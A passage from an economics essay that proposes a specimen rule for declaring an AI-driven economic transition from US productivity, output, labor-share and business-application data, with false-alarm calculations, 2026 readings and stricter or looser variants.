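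Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Productivity grew 2.3% a year through the third quarter of 2026, so it needs to grow only about 0.8% a year from now on for him to win. Even if trend growth fell back to the 1.5% of the last business cycle, he would still win about 90% of the time, assuming growth is as noisy as it was in 2013–2019 and ignoring data revisions.

But a win would be poor evidence of a transition, because the 1.8% threshold is below the average since 1947 and much of the lead built up before AI could have had a large effect. The bet was a good test of whether the slow growth of the 2010s would continue, which is what the two economists disagreed about.

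### A specimen rule

The rule below is only an illustration. Reasonable people could choose other series and numbers, but a complete rule needs an entry in every row.

| Part of the rule | Specimen |
| --- | --- |
| Series and publishers | Labor productivity, real output and labor's share of income in the US nonfarm business sector (Bureau of Labor Statistics); high-propensity business applications (Census Bureau) |
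| Data vintage | The figures available on 31 December each year, saved that day. A signal becomes a declaration only if it survives the next annual revision |
| Baseline | Productivity: growth of 3% a year. Output: growth of 5% a year. Labor's share: its 1997–2019 trend, extended. Applications: their 2021–2024 level, growing 1.4% a year |
| Size | Productivity growth of at least 4.5%; output growth above 5%; labor's share at least 3 points below its baseline; applications at least 20% above theirs |
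| Duration | An average over the latest 12 quarters |
| Number that must agree | Three: productivity, output and at least one of the other two |
| Attribution test | Productivity growth must have risen more in industries exposed to AI, by a wider margin than in any three-year period from 1990 to 2019. Exposure scores must date from before 2027 |
| Accepted false-alarm rate | No more than 5% per decade for the productivity condition, even if trend growth is 3% |

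The productivity baseline is 3.0%, the faster of the two postwar growth rates in Kahn and Rich's model. It is deliberately high because a repeat of the 1990s boom shouldn't count as a transition. The threshold is 4.5%, halfway between the baseline and 6%, which would be twice the best pace that ordinary technology has produced.

Output has to grow quickly too because productivity can jump in a recession, as it did in the second quarter of 2020. The 5% baseline is about the pace of 1995–2000.

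The rule includes labor's share because of the English evidence. If much of the Industrial Revolution appeared as a fall in the importance of land, an AI transition might appear partly as a fall in the importance of labor. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labor's share drops almost 15 percentage points by 2030. A rise in business applications could also be evidence of a transition, since Stripe's claim was about new firms, but the rule doesn't require one.

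The attribution test works like the false-date placebo described earlier. Because there are ten separate three-year periods from 1990 to 2019, the test would have about a 1 in 11 chance of passing even if AI had no effect. If the other conditions hold but this one fails, the accurate announcement would be that growth has left its past range for an unknown reason.

The false-alarm rate for the productivity condition follows from the noise in quarterly growth. If the trend is 3%, the chance that the average of $n$ independent quarters reaches 4.5% is

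$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{4.5 - 3}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quarterly growth and $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. With the 2.0 points of 2013–2019 and 12 quarters, $P$ is 0.47%. Ten yearly checks then produce a false alarm at most 4.6% of the time, within the accepted rate. The other conditions would lower this further.

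### What the specimen rule gives for 2026

None of the conditions is close to being met.

| Series | Latest evidence | Needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labor productivity growth | 2.4% over the latest year, and about 2.5% a year since early 2023 | 4.5% |
| Output growth | 2.6% over the latest year | More than 5% |
| Labor's share of income | Capital's share was on its old upward trend in July, so labor's share was probably near its own trend | 3 points below trend |
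| High-propensity applications | About 5% below baseline | 20% above |

This is only a rehearsal, because the thresholds were set with the 2026 data already known. The first real test would come in December 2027. For the productivity condition to hold then, productivity would have to grow almost 9% in a single year, because two of the three years in the average have already passed. For it to hold in December 2028, growth would have to average about 5.5% over the next two years.

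In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output growth would average roughly 9% a year over the three years before the December 2029 check, so the rule would almost certainly signal a transition by then, and perhaps a year earlier. In their substantial scenario, growth would average about 4% over the same period, and the rule would not signal a transition until the early 2030s, even if growth held at 5.4%. The rule would never detect their modest scenario, or the 4–5% growth that Moll and Imas expect. Lower thresholds would suit those who consider these outcomes a transition, but the rule might then be unable to distinguish AI from another dot-com boom.

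### Stricter and looser versions

A longer average gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a change. The table keeps the 4.5% threshold and covers only productivity. The false-alarm columns are based on a 3% trend and one check a year for ten years. The last two columns show how many quarters of faster growth it would take for the average to pass the threshold, starting from 2.3% growth and ignoring noise.

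| Version | False alarms per decade, noise of 2013–2019 | False alarms per decade, with the pandemic's noise | Delay if growth jumps to 6% | Delay if growth jumps to 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looser: 4 quarters | 50% | 90% | 3 quarters | 1 quarter |
| Specimen: 12 quarters | At most 5% | At most 54% | 8 quarters | 3 quarters |
| Stricter: 20 quarters | At most 0.4% | At most 27% | 12 quarters | 4 quarters |

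The yearly schedule can add up to a year to these delays, and waiting for the annual revision adds most of another.

The strict version takes only three more quarters than the loose one to detect a jump to 15%, so people who expect an explosion have little reason to accept the loose version's extra false alarms. The choice is harder for moderate accelerations, such as a jump to 6%, which the strict version takes more than two years longer to detect.

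The main weakness appears in the pandemic-noise column. Another shock like 2020 could make even the specimen rule's productivity condition unreliable, so the rule also needs the output condition. The looser version's false-alarm rate falls from 50% to about 13% per decade if trend growth stays at its recent 2.3% instead of 3%.

An even looser rule, based on a single quarter, would already have declared a transition. The current estimate for the third quarter of 2026 is 4.9%, above the 4.5% threshold, though the November estimate was below it. With a trend of 3%, a one-quarter rule has a 23% chance of a false alarm in each quarter and would almost certainly produce one within a decade.

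The right version depends on what people will do when the rule is met. A government could use the four-quarter version to decide when to collect more data or prepare support for displaced workers, since preparing too early does little harm. The 12- or 20-quarter version is safer for rewriting long-term budget forecasts. A publisher could use both, as long as it gives the results different names, such as "alert" and "declaration", and doesn't switch to the looser version after seeing the data.
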